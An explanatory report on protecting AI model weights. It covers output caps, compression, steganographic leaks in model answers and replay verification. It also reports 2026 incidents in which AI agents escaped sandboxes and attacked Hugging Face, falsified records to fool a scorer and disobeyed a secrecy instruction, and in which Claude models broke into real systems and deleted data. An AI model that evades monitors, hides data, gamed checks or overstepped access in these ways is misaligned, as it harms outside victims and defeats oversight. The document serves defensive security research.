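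Greenblatt based his estimate of the output on how companies spend money. If a company expected a model to generate far more text than it was trained on, it would do better to spend more on training a better model. Over its lifetime, a company's best model therefore probably generates at most 10 or 100 times as many tokens as it was trained on, and may generate fewer than it was trained on. Under the "Chinchilla" rule for using a training budget efficiently, a model has about one weight for every 20 training tokens. Greenblatt concluded that the total output would probably be at most a few orders of magnitude larger than the weights, and possibly smaller.

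He illustrated this with a hypothetical future model, with 100 terabytes of weights, that writes a short book for each of the world's 8 billion people. At 100,000 tokens per book, that is 8 × 10¹⁴ tokens. If the company could compress them to 0.1 bits each, they would take up 10 terabytes. A thief who used the entire connection for the time needed to send all those books would get only a tenth of the uncompressed weights.

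Greenblatt would shrink the answers by splitting the system into an inner data centre, which holds the protected model, and an outer one, which serves customers. Both run the same weaker model, whose theft the company could tolerate. The weaker model predicts each token of the answer, and the inner data centre sends only the information that the outer one needs to correct the predictions. With this technique, called arithmetic coding, a token to which the weaker model assigned probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits to send. A token with a probability of 90 percent takes 0.15 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 takes about 10.

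In a small experiment for the post, Greenblatt's colleague Fabien Roger compressed text to below 1 bit per token, but reaching 0.1 bits looked unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the 8 billion books would take up 100 terabytes, as much as the weights.

Much of what a model processes never has to leave the data centre. The prompt doesn't need to be sent back, because the customer already has it. If the model writes several drafts, the company can send only the best one and keep the model's intermediate reasoning inside unless a monitoring system flags it for review. The company's own researchers, who may use the model heavily, could work in a neighbouring data centre with its own cap on outgoing data.

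Greenblatt would enforce the cap with several independent devices that monitor the same fibre-optic cable through physical splitters. The cable would also be slow enough that sending out the weights would take a long time even if every device failed.

He thought there was about a 25 percent chance that the proposal would cheaply ensure that attackers had to defeat the data centre's physical security to get the weights, and about a 60 percent chance that caps and compression would at least be a useful line of defence. These were personal guesses, and he said he was not a security expert. He has since become somewhat less optimistic. In a note on the forum version of his post, he wrote that companies had begun to favour smaller models, whose weights are easier to send. The growth of hidden reasoning partly makes up for this, because customers usually don't need to receive it.

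### How far the answers can shrink

Newer estimates of traffic are less favourable than Greenblatt's example. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, 2026) estimates that OpenAI outputs roughly 1 terabyte of text a day and that a frontier model is roughly the same size. On those figures, a cap just high enough to serve customers would delay a thief by only about a day. One reader of the post used public statements about traffic and model sizes to estimate 1 to 10 terabytes for both the weights and each data centre's daily output. Both estimates are very rough, but under either one, a busy model can output as much data in text as its weights contain within days.

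Compression improves on this. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) measured how far a company could shrink its models' answers. The table applies the paper's results to Rinberg's estimate of 1 terabyte for both text and weights.

| What the company sends | Share of original size | Delay for the thief |
|---|---|---|
| The full text | 1 | 1 day |
| Text compressed with a general language model | 0.18 | 5.6 days |
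| The same, with small add-ons trained for each subject | 0.09 | 11 days |
| A terse rewrite, then compressed | 0.03 | 33 days |

The results in the second and third rows come from real conversations between people and chatbots, and the customer receives exactly the original text. The result in the last row comes from mathematics and programming problems, and the method changes the wording, so the result may not apply when a customer asks for a letter or a contract.

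Rinberg and colleagues also tested a much more extreme method, in which a small model, Claude Haiku, attempts a problem and then asks a stronger one, Claude Opus, ten yes/no questions about its solution. Only the ten answers, at one bit each, have to leave the protected systems. The questions don't have to be sent, because the stronger model's side can run an identical copy of Haiku to generate the same questions. Haiku then revises its solution. On easier benchmarks, it solved 23 to 72 percent of the problems that only Opus had solved before, and on harder ones, 7 to 38 percent.

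Haiku achieved much of that gain without Opus, however. On a school mathematics set, it recovered 19 percent of such problems when it answered its own questions, compared with 23 percent when Opus answered them. On mathematics competition problems, it did slightly better alone (11 percent, against 7 percent with Opus). Rinberg says the method is not ready for production, and a company would have to use ordinary compression whenever it failed.

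### How far the weights can shrink

The delays in that table assume that the thief sends the weights uncompressed. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, usually up to about fourfold, but the compressed model still has to work well and run fast. A thief can compress the weights more than that, because he can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it with further training on his own machines, which costs far less than training a model from scratch.

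Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how much difference this makes. They compressed two small open models from Alibaba that originally used 16 bits per weight, trained the damaged copies further, and gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Bits per weight | Compression factor | MMLU score |
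|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 1 | 56.5 |
| | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

Compressing the smaller model by a factor of 14 (which the paper rounds up to 16) lowered its score by only 1.6 points. Repairing the copy took 1 billion training tokens, about 0.01 percent of the number used to train the original. Random weights given the same training scored no better than guessing, so the copy's knowledge came from the compressed file.

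The paper's description of the damage as "minimal" is generous. The repaired copy was noticeably worse at predicting ordinary web text, with its average error rising from 3.28 to 3.69. That makes it about as uncertain as if it had 50 percent more candidates for every next token (e^0.41 ≈ 1.5). A multiple-choice exam also doesn't show whether a repaired frontier model could still carry out the long programming tasks that make it worth stealing.

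The larger model lost 22 points at a factor of only 11, but Brown and colleagues gave it just 50 million tokens of repair training, a twentieth of what the smaller one got, so this doesn't show that larger models are harder to compress. They suspect larger models are easier to compress, because the weights of Llama-3-70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, stayed close to their original values even at a factor of 160. But they did not run full evaluations of that model, so nobody knows whether it would still have been useful. The experiments support a factor of around 14 for one small model, and the factor of 100 in the paper's abstract is an extrapolation.

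The factor of 14 applies to weights stored at 16 bits each, so a defender has to adjust it for the format actually in use. If a company already stores its weights at 8 bits each, a thief can shrink the file only about sevenfold.

### Theft times and detection

Brown and colleagues then estimated how long a theft would take from a service with 100 million daily users. Their model has 1.8 trillion weights at 2 bytes each, or 3.6 terabytes. The thief can't simply send the file, because the company inspects outgoing traffic, so he has to hide it in answers to accounts he controls. At the upper end of their assumptions, he has 200,000 accounts and can use a tenth of the data that each receives. Their inputs give these times:

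| What each user receives per day | Full weights | Weights compressed 32 times |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| The same plus 1 image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| The same plus 30 minutes of voice | 5.9 days | 4.4 hours |
| The same plus 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

The paper calls a compression factor of 32 extreme, and that factor is slightly above the level at which the smaller test model lost 8 points. With a factor of 14, the text-only theft would take about 430 days. The type of output the company sells affects this time even more than compression does, because adding a single image a day shortens the theft about fiftyfold.

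A cap on outgoing data slows a theft, but the delay protects the weights only if someone is likely to notice the theft in the meantime. If the company has a constant chance *p* of noticing it each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)ᵀ, where *T* is the number of days the theft takes. Brown and colleagues set *p* at 0.1 percent, assuming that attackers would hold back to stay hidden. At that rate, the 188-day theft succeeds 83 percent of the time. If the company had a 2 percent chance of noticing each day, the theft would succeed only about 2 percent of the time. The daily chance would probably rise with the thief's activity, which Brown and colleagues leave out of their calculation.

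The company's compression and the thief's partly cancel each other out. With Rinberg's figures of 1 terabyte of daily text and 1 terabyte of weights, a company that compresses its text to 9% of its size needs to send 90 gigabytes a day. If the thief compresses the weights by a factor of 14, he needs to send 71 gigabytes. At 90 gigabytes a day, he could finish in 19 hours by taking over the whole connection.

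Customers would notice if every answer stopped for 19 hours. A thief who wants the service to keep running can use only the gap between the cap and normal traffic. If the cap is 20 percent above normal traffic, the gap is 18 gigabytes a day and the theft takes four days. When a reader raised this point, Rinberg agreed and said the cap gives defenders time to detect the theft and respond. Without a cap, a thief could copy everything in one burst and would not care about getting caught afterwards.

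### Making the weights harder to steal

Brown and colleagues also tested three changes to the weights. In the first, they trained a small model so that its weights had fewer patterns that compression could use. This made the weights 3 to 10 percent harder to compress, which would lengthen a 14-day theft by about a day at most.

The second defence, which Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research proposed in 2023, changes the weights at regular intervals without affecting the model's answers. Pieces that a thief copied before and after a change would not fit together. But Shlegeris recognised that a thief could convert the pieces back to a common form. Brown and colleagues found this easy for a single layer but much harder for a whole model in their tests, so the defence may still hinder a thief.

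The third is a forensic watermark, a hidden 128-bit label in the weights that records when and where a copy was in use. The label takes a tenth of a second to compute. It does not slow the theft, but it can help a company recognize a stolen model and find out which data centre lost it. Brown and colleagues consider it the most promising of the three. In their tests, the label survived further training on 1.2 million tokens without errors. That is a mild test, since they used 1 billion tokens to repair a compressed model, and they did not check whether a thief could remove the label on purpose.

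### Caps in practice

Anthropic has limited outbound data since it introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It called these limits preliminary and more experimental than its other new controls, most of which follow established practice. The company hopes to lower the limits enough that an attacker who has taken over much of its systems would find it very difficult to send out the weights before someone notices. Anthropic's announcement doesn't give the permitted rate, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

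At that stage the controls worked at least partly as an alarm. Unusual bandwidth use can indicate theft, and security systems can then block the traffic. Setting limits also forced Anthropic to find out how data was leaving its systems, which it says improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic regards the limits as preparation because it may eventually have to keep its weights on isolated networks.

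The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further by requiring hardware to enforce the cap on everything that leaves a weight enclave. It does not yet set a number, because the right cap depends on the size of the model and how long the company wants to delay its theft. For example, to delay the theft of a 2-terabyte model for a year with a 16-fold margin, the cap would have to be about 4 kilobytes a second, which still allows more than 100,000 pages of text a day.

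Such a low cap is conceivable because the SL5 network has no outside customers. The draft also suggests ways to send less data. Systems that need a lot of data from the model can move into the enclave with it. The enclave can strip out the model's reasoning before it passes on an answer, or combine the results of many runs into a summary. A protected model that designs experiments can send out only a high-level plan, which less capable models outside turn into code. This approach assumes that the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, and the draft says a company needs other controls if it isn't.

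### Where a cap does not help

Limiting outgoing data works least well for small models. A model with 100 billion weights at 1 byte each takes up 100 gigabytes, which a thief could send at 100 kilobytes a second in under 12 days. Compressed to 1.15 bits per weight, it would take less than two days. Companies also tend to use their smaller models for most of their traffic, so these models need a higher cap. The problem is worst for the small add-ons that adapt a public model to a company's private data, which may be only 10 to 200 megabytes. Rinberg estimates that a team of about 20 people generates 0.7 gigabytes of output a day, and at that rate a thief could send out an add-on in 20 minutes to several hours, depending on its size.

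The assumption also fails for video, because the legitimate output is too large. One ordinary high-definition stream uses about 5 megabits (625 kilobytes) a second, more than six times the cap in the example above. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images and sound, and limiting the traffic between them. The language model then sends only text, so its cap can stay low. This does not protect the weights of the video model, which still has to send video.

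Training across several sites needs a fast connection, as theft does, because both involve moving a very large amount of data. In ordinary distributed training, sites exchange a correction for every weight, so a single uncompressed update for a 2-terabyte model is also 2 terabytes. At 100 kilobytes a second, it would take 231 days to arrive, and training requires many updates. A link fast enough for ordinary training could also be used to steal the weights, so Thiergart and colleagues put such transfers on encrypted drives. Sending one drive a day with a 2-terabyte update averages 23 megabytes a second, but the delay between updates still rules out ordinary training methods.

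Those deliveries also create a route that network caps don't cover. A courier or technician could get around a 231-day limit in a few minutes by walking out with a 2-terabyte drive. Encryption protects an official delivery only if the thief doesn't have the key, and a spy inside could make his own copy. Greenblatt would therefore build the data centre with a single entrance, search everyone who leaves, and have staff work in groups of five who watch one another. He still considered it a big win to force attackers into physical theft, since breaking into a guarded building is much riskier than hacking it from abroad.

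An intruder may not need to copy the weights, since he could run the model on the company's own machines for as long as he stays hidden. A short answer to a dangerous question fits under any workable cap on outgoing data. A cap also does not protect the know-how for training a model, which RAND warns can leak even through a visible screen.

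## Detecting weights hidden in a model's answers

Even a tight limit on outbound data has to let answers through to customers, and a thief who controls the server that writes them can hide pieces of the weights in the wording. For example, wherever "big" and "large" would both fit, "big" could stand for 0 and "large" for 1. An accomplice with an ordinary customer account could collect the answers and read off the bits. Hiding data in innocent-looking material is called steganography.

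Filters that read the answers catch only clumsy attempts. A pattern search can flag long strings of digits. A perplexity filter, which Karvonen proposed in 2024, uses a second language model to flag improbable text, but a thief can evade it by choosing only plausible words. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2002 theorem that applies to all practical detectors. If basic cryptography works, then for any such detector there is some way of hiding messages, though possibly a slow one, that the detector catches hardly more often than it flags honest text. The hidden message can be almost as large as the randomness in the text allows, so the paper's proposed defence removes nearly all of that randomness.

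### Replaying an answer

For each new token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. A short piece of ordinary code, the sampler, then picks one at random, favouring high scores. Many servers use the Gumbel-Max rule:

Y* = argmaxᵢ (ℓᵢ / T + gᵢ)

Here ℓᵢ is the score of token *i*, T is the temperature (a setting that controls how varied the answers are), and gᵢ is a random number for that token. The server divides each score by the temperature, adds the token's random number, and picks the token Y* with the highest total. The random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, so the server picks each token with exactly the probability the model assigns to it.

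A computer generates random numbers with a formula that starts from a number called the seed, and the same seed always gives the same numbers. Suppose the temperature is 1, "big" scores 2.0 and "large" scores 1.5, and the seed gives them random numbers of 0.3 and 1.1. The totals are 2.3 and 2.6, so the server must output "large". A second server with the same weights, prompt and seed will get the same totals. If the customer received "big", the first server may have selected the word some other way.

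The system that Rinberg and colleagues designed works as follows:

1. A gateway between the server and the customers logs every prompt, answer and seed.
2. An isolated verification server picks some of the logged answers at random.
3. At each position in an answer, it works out which token the seed prescribes and compares this with the token that the customer received.
4. The security team investigates if the differences exceed a set threshold.

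In step 3, the verification server always continues from the text the customer actually received. Otherwise, after a single different word, the rest of the replay would fail to match. Because the whole answer already exists, the server can process all positions in one pass, typically 3 to 10 times as fast as writing them one by one. The company can also check a random sample instead of every answer. If 1 percent of answers contained hidden data, a sample of 460 would include at least one of them with 99 percent probability.

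### Why honest servers produce mismatches

A single mismatch doesn't prove that something is wrong, because honest servers produce mismatches too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) attributes these to rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the result. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because the computer rounds 1004 to 1000 each time, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1010. The order of addition on an AI chip depends on the type of chip, the software, and how many other requests the server is handling.

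Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, have another source of noise, because the choice of sub-networks can depend on other customers' requests. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a large Qwen model from Alibaba produced 80 different answers when given the same prompt 1,000 times with random sampling switched off.

Rounding errors are small, so they usually change the outcome only when two tokens are nearly tied. Rounding would seldom overturn the 0.3 lead that "large" had in the example above, but it could easily overturn a lead of 0.001. When Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with a shared seed, more than 98 percent of tokens matched, and where they differed there were usually only two or three candidates. They therefore score each mismatch by subtracting the total of the token the customer received from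 the total of the token that should have won. The score is close to zero for a near-tie and rises as the gap between the two totals grows.

A company could also remove the noise by using existing software that makes the calculations come out identically however busy the server is, as long as the model, program and chip stay the same. Any mismatch would then be suspicious. Karvonen and colleagues expect that services with several types of chip and custom software will still need a statistical test. They did not test their method with speculative decoding, a common speed-up in which a small model drafts tokens for the large one to accept or reject. They sketch a check for one version of it, but this check would require the server to log how it arrived at each token.

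Replaying answers also reveals bugs, so it is useful even to a company whose weights no one tries to steal. Anthropic once had a sampling bug that went unnoticed for weeks and sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts.

### A bound on the leak

Because the company has to tolerate near-ties, a thief can hide data in them. Rinberg and colleagues calculate the most that he could hide. Let Aₜ be the set of tokens that the verification server would accept at position *t*. Choosing one of them conveys at most log₂ |Aₜ| bits, where |Aₜ| is the number of tokens in the set, so a whole answer can leak at most

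Σₜ log₂ |Aₜ| bits.

A position with one acceptable token can leak nothing, since log₂ 1 = 0, and a position with two can leak at most one bit. If 2 percent of the positions in a 500-token answer have two acceptable tokens and the rest have one, the answer can leak at most 10 bits.

Formally, if the verification server would accept *N* different answers, the probability that a thief can get an *n*-bit secret out in one unflagged answer is at most N / 2ⁿ. In the example, *N* is 2¹⁰, so a thief with a 256-bit secret has practically no chance of sending it in one answer and has to spread it over at least 26 answers. The bound holds however the thief encodes the data, and even if his accomplice knows the seed.

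Rinberg and colleagues used a score to decide which tokens to accept, but in tests about 0.1 percent of honest tokens received the worst possible score. They therefore added a second check, based on how highly the model had ranked the token before the sampler added the random numbers. A token that fails the first check but ranks near the top is labeled "suspicious". If the cutoff is the top eight, such a token can carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of hidden data. A token that fails both checks is labeled "dangerous".

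They tested this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion weights, using 500 prompts from real chatbot conversations. On the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method limited the leak to less than 0.5 percent of what the thief could otherwise send, so a 1-terabyte theft that would have taken a day would take more than 200 days.

The paper gives the false-positive rate for this result as 10⁻² (1 percent) in one place and 10⁻² percent (0.01 percent) in another. At 1 percent of tokens, someone investigating the flags would find an average of five false ones in a 500-token answer from an honest server, while at 0.01 percent only about one such answer in twenty would contain any.

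The 200-fold figure also somewhat overstates the defence's effect. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that a completely free choice of token can carry about 16 bits, and the defence limits a thief to 0.5 percent of that, or 0.08 bits. But ordinary text contains only roughly 1 bit of information per token, so the defence slows a thief who wants his answers to read naturally by perhaps twelvefold. However, the bound assumes he can use every token that the verification server would accept, and a real scheme would probably leak less. Hostile prompts can also weaken the defence. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) puts the slowdown under such prompts at 60 to 118 times, depending on the model, and recommends adjusting the thresholds to how predictable the text is.

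### A running test

A company that checks answers for months will see many odd tokens from honest servers, so if it raises an alarm at the first dangerous one, it will eventually accuse an honest server. Rinberg and colleagues left each company to decide how to combine the evidence from many answers. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) offers a test that a company can check after every answer, for as long as it likes, with at most a 1 percent chance of ever raising a false alarm.

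Simply counting the answers that contain a mismatch would not work, as their measurements on honest servers show. (A "dense" model uses all its weights for every token.)

| Model | Type | Tokens that mismatch | Answers with at least one mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Dense | 0.40% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | Dense | 0.55% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Mixture of experts | 1.65% | 74.8% |
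| OLMoE-1B-7B | Mixture of experts | 1.75% | 87.2% |

These servers handled one request at a time, so a busy commercial service may well be noisier.

The test therefore also uses the margin, the gap between the two highest totals at the position of the mismatch. Among honest tokens, 10 to 40 percent mismatched where the margin was smallest, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent where it was largest.

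Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues first calibrate the test on honest answers. They use 125 answers to choose seven margin thresholds, the lowest of which is zero. Each threshold defines an event, which happens when an answer contains a mismatch with at least that margin. They then use another 125 answers to estimate how often each event happens on an honest server. Because this sample is small, the test uses a cautious upper limit *q* on that rate instead of the observed share. Even for an event that none of the 125 answers triggers, *q* is about 5.6 percent, so a larger calibration set would make the test more sensitive.

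The test then keeps a running score of the evidence for each event, which starts at 1. After every answer, it multiplies the score by

1 + λ (A − q),

where A is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The number λ sets how strongly the test reacts, and it depends only on earlier answers. It is zero while the event looks no more common than *q*, and grows as the event becomes more frequent. Suppose *q* is 10 percent, but the event has happened in about 30 percent of answers so far. The formula for λ then gives (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 2.2. An answer with the event triples the evidence, and an answer without it reduces the evidence by 22 percent. If this continues, the evidence more than quadruples every ten answers.

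The alarm goes off when the average of the seven scores reaches 200. A single score can set it off alone by reaching 1,400, which would take just under 50 answers in this example.

The 1 percent limit allows 0.5 percent for each of two risks. The first comes from the updates, which work like bets. On an honest server, each event happens no more often than *q*, so each bet is fair at best. A gambler who starts with $1, never borrows, and makes only such bets has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching $200. The second risk is that events were so rare in the calibration sample that one of the limits on their frequency was set too low.

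This guarantee holds only while conditions match those during calibration. New chips or different kinds of customer questions can require recalibration. The server must also be uncompromised during calibration, because a thief already inside would make his own leak look normal.

### Which attacks the test caught

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tried the test against two kinds of attacker. An attacker without the seed can see which tokens are plausible but not which one the seed prescribes, so some of the tokens he sends score far below the prescribed one. An attacker with the seed can work out the prescribed token and the runner-up, and he swaps them only when they are nearly tied, which is also when honest mismatches occur. The researchers drew 1,000 streams of 250 answers for each setting.

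| Model | Without the seed: bits leaked per token | Without the seed: median answers until alarm | With the seed: streams caught, by bits leaked per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.105 | 6 | 0% at 0.0069; 46% at 0.0182; 100% at 0.0357 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.183 | 9 | 6% at 0.0103; 100% at 0.0258 and 0.0474 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.159 | 10 | 0% at 0.0096 and 0.0238; 2% at 0.0464 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.120 | 14 | 0% at 0.0068, 0.0165 and 0.0304 |

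The test caught every stream from attackers without the seed and raised no false alarms. Against attackers with the seed, results depended heavily on the model. On Qwen3-32B, the test caught a leak of 0.0258 bits per token after a median of 85 answers, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it missed a faster leak of 0.0304 bits per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B is one of the two mixture-of-experts models tested, and both produce honest mismatches at wide margins more often, which raises the limits *q* so that the attacker's near-ties no longer stand out. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues caution that four models are too few to attribute this to the mixture-of-experts design itself.

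For comparison, they also ran the classification by Rinberg and colleagues with an alarm at the first dangerous token, a rule that Rinberg and colleagues had not proposed. This rule flagged at least 98 percent of honest streams and missed every attack without the seed. The attacker sends only tokens that the model ranks highly, which count as suspicious rather than dangerous. An honest server, however, sometimes has to pick a low-ranked token because of the seed, and a mismatch there counts as dangerous. The comparison shows that a company needs a careful way to combine the evidence.

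The results come from small models, and the 1,000 streams for each setting were resampled from the same 250 answers. The leak rates are theoretical, because nobody sent and decoded a real file. An accomplice can decode the tested schemes only if the service reveals the probabilities of the most likely tokens, which Anthropic's interface does not do. The accomplice could still use a slower code that relies on the text alone.

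A company can try to keep the seed from an attacker by running the sampler on a separate, isolated component. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not assume the seed would stay secret if an attacker took over the whole server, so it is safer to plan with the results for attackers who have the seed.

### Years for the weights, a second for a key

If a server produces 10,000 tokens a second and a thief hides 0.03 bits in each, about the rate that the test missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B, the thief gets 300 bits a second. A 2-terabyte model is 16 trillion bits, so stealing it at that rate would take 53 billion seconds, or about 1,700 years.

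A thief who controls a company's entire service would be much faster. Rinberg estimates that OpenAI generates 1 terabyte of text a day, or around 220 billion tokens. At that volume, leaking 2 terabytes would take six and a half years, or less than six months if the thief first compressed the weights by a factor of 14. Someone would still have a long time to notice the theft, but the stolen model might still be worth having by the end.

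Small secrets take far less time to leak than the weights do. At 300 bits a second, a 256-bit encryption key leaks in 0.85 seconds. Rinberg and colleagues point out that a thief who has copied an encrypted backup of the weights from another system needs only the key to decrypt it.

Even an attack that the test catches can be fast enough to leak a key. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the attacker without the seed set off the alarm after a median of 14 answers. At about 280 tokens per answer and 0.12 bits per token, he could have sent about 470 bits by then. A company should therefore keep such keys off the machines that answer customers. It could also hold back each answer until the verification server has checked it, and regenerate any that fail, but customers would have to wait longer.

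### Trusting the verification server

Replaying answers shifts much of the trust from the server that generates them to the server that checks them, which also holds a copy of the weights. The checking server is easier to protect because it can run simple code on isolated hardware managed by a separate team. It also only has to report a verdict, so the limit on how much data it can send out can be very low.

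The log must also be a complete record of what was sent. An intruder who can send one answer and log another will pass every check, and so will one who can predict which answers the company will check. An intruder who can influence the seed could try seeds until a normally generated answer happened to contain the bits he wanted, and every token would match. The method also doesn't cover signals outside the text, such as tiny delays between tokens.

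Rinberg and colleagues also note that the method does not protect against a model that reveals its own weights as its intended behaviour. Of the method's limits, this one matters most for misalignment. Replay shows only whether the server ran the model faithfully. Suppose a model can read the file that holds its weights, and its training has led it to hide pieces of that file in its answers. The verification server runs the same model on the same input with the same seed, so it produces the same tokens and finds nothing wrong, and only a limit on outbound data would slow the leak.

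## The model itself as an insider threat

Replay can't catch a misaligned model, which Thiergart and colleagues count as an insider. The model already works within the company's systems, writes code there, and may run the experiments that shape its successor.

A misaligned model could copy its own weights to machines outside the company's control, which researchers call self-exfiltration. It could also stay where it is and misuse the company's computing power or sabotage its research. A human attacker could cause similar harm without stealing anything, by corrupting the model or the system that monitors it. Of these, only self-exfiltration requires moving terabytes of data, so a defence that relies on the weights being large does little to prevent the others.

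A model could sabotage research in undramatic ways. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* gives the examples of altering some numbers, burying an inconvenient result and steering researchers towards dead ends. Such sabotage is hard to catch because nobody knows in advance what the right result is. A model that isn't hostile might still reduce oversight because oversight gets in the way of a task it is trying too hard to finish.

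### What self-exfiltration would take

Running a model does not give it access to its own weights. A server reads the weights and produces text, and a separate, isolated computer called a sandbox usually carries out any commands in the text. To copy itself, the model would have to get from the sandbox to the machines that store the weights, send the file out, and find somewhere to run it. A 2-terabyte model needs at least eleven AI chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the weights. Compressed 14-fold, the file would fit on one such chip, but the copy would need further training to repair the damage caused by compression.

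The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has measured the capabilities that self-replication requires. In controlled settings, success rates rose from under 5 percent to over 60 percent in two years. These rates don't measure a model's chance of escaping from a real company, which would be trying to stop it. If an escape took four steps with a 60 percent chance each, all four would succeed only about 13 percent of the time (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13), even without that resistance. But a company that runs tens of thousands of agents gives them many attempts.

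Several incidents in 2026 showed what models do on real systems when nobody has asked them to escape.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It gave the tasks to agents, which are models that work through a long task by issuing commands. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products so that it could measure the models' full ability.

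The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. The agents rarely gave up. They found a way to exchange messages inside OpenAI's systems, got onto the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI models, and its investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days.

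According to OpenAI's technical report, between July 11 and 13 the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They obtained login details, some internal data and four private code repositories. They also altered one repository, but the change never reached Hugging Face's products.

The agents also got far into OpenAI's own systems. By July 19, they had administrator access to a research cluster that supported the sandboxes and had reached login tokens for the service where OpenAI keeps its cloud secrets. An alert that day led OpenAI to the agents. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier without knowing who was behind it.

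OpenAI does not list model weights among what the agents took. The private test files it describes were 16 and 731 megabytes, and the larger is less than 1/2,000 the size of a 2-terabyte model. By July 23, OpenAI had locked down the weights of the internal research model that had led the attack. It then moved the copies to restricted storage and began encrypting them with new keys.

The agents' aim was narrow, which may be one reason they left the weights alone. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) described the models as fixated on finding solutions to the test. METR concluded from about 1,300 transcripts that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most already had the answers they needed but expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. The scorer made no such check,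 so the attack gained them nothing. An agent with the same access and a reason to take the weights would have been far more dangerous.

The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their work so that the scorer would not notice the cheating. METR found small falsifications, in which an agent ran a different command from the one it appeared to run, in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. Both may be right, since a log can record exactly what an agent typed and still mislead a reader about what the computer did.

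An internal team at OpenAI noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May. When the agents' activity crashed an internal service in early July, the people leading the response did not understand what those messages meant, and the tests resumed within days.

### The model that posted to GitHub

On July 20, the day before it announced its role in the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had disobeyed an instruction to keep its test results private. Transformer reports that the model broke through to the internet and published the results on GitHub, a public code-sharing website. No weights left the company in this case.

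Transformer also cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI model used inside the company had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how agents could free themselves from the company's restrictions. OpenAI withdrew the model that had posted to GitHub, improved its safeguards, and then resumed using it internally. The public learned of the incident at least ten weeks after it happened.

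### Claude models in real organizations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. It has since described four incidents, all in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. The partner had left internet access open by mistake, while the instructions told the models that they had none. Anthropic reports the following:

| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
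| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database |
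| Internal research model | 1 | Broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped when it concluded that they were real |

None of these was an attempt at self-exfiltration, and Anthropic found that the models pursued nothing beyond the exercise. The runs took place in the partner's environment, so they did not test the defences around Anthropic's weights, but they do show some of the skills that an escaped copy would need. For example, Mythos 5 looked for money to pay for a phone number, which it needed to open an email account, and found a free alternative when that failed.

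Whether these incidents were accidents or misalignment depends on how the models interpreted the evidence they had. In July, Anthropic said the models had apparently mistaken the real internet for part of a simulation. It later withdrew that explanation for Mythos 5. Its researchers restarted the model at points in the original run and edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real. Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission to attack. When the researchers added hints that it did not have permission, it went ahead much less often.

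Anthropic's testing before release had found milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning, but nothing that indicated behavior this severe. The company had never run a test in which the model got mixed signals about whether its environment was real and could not solve the task within the rules, but it has now added one. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

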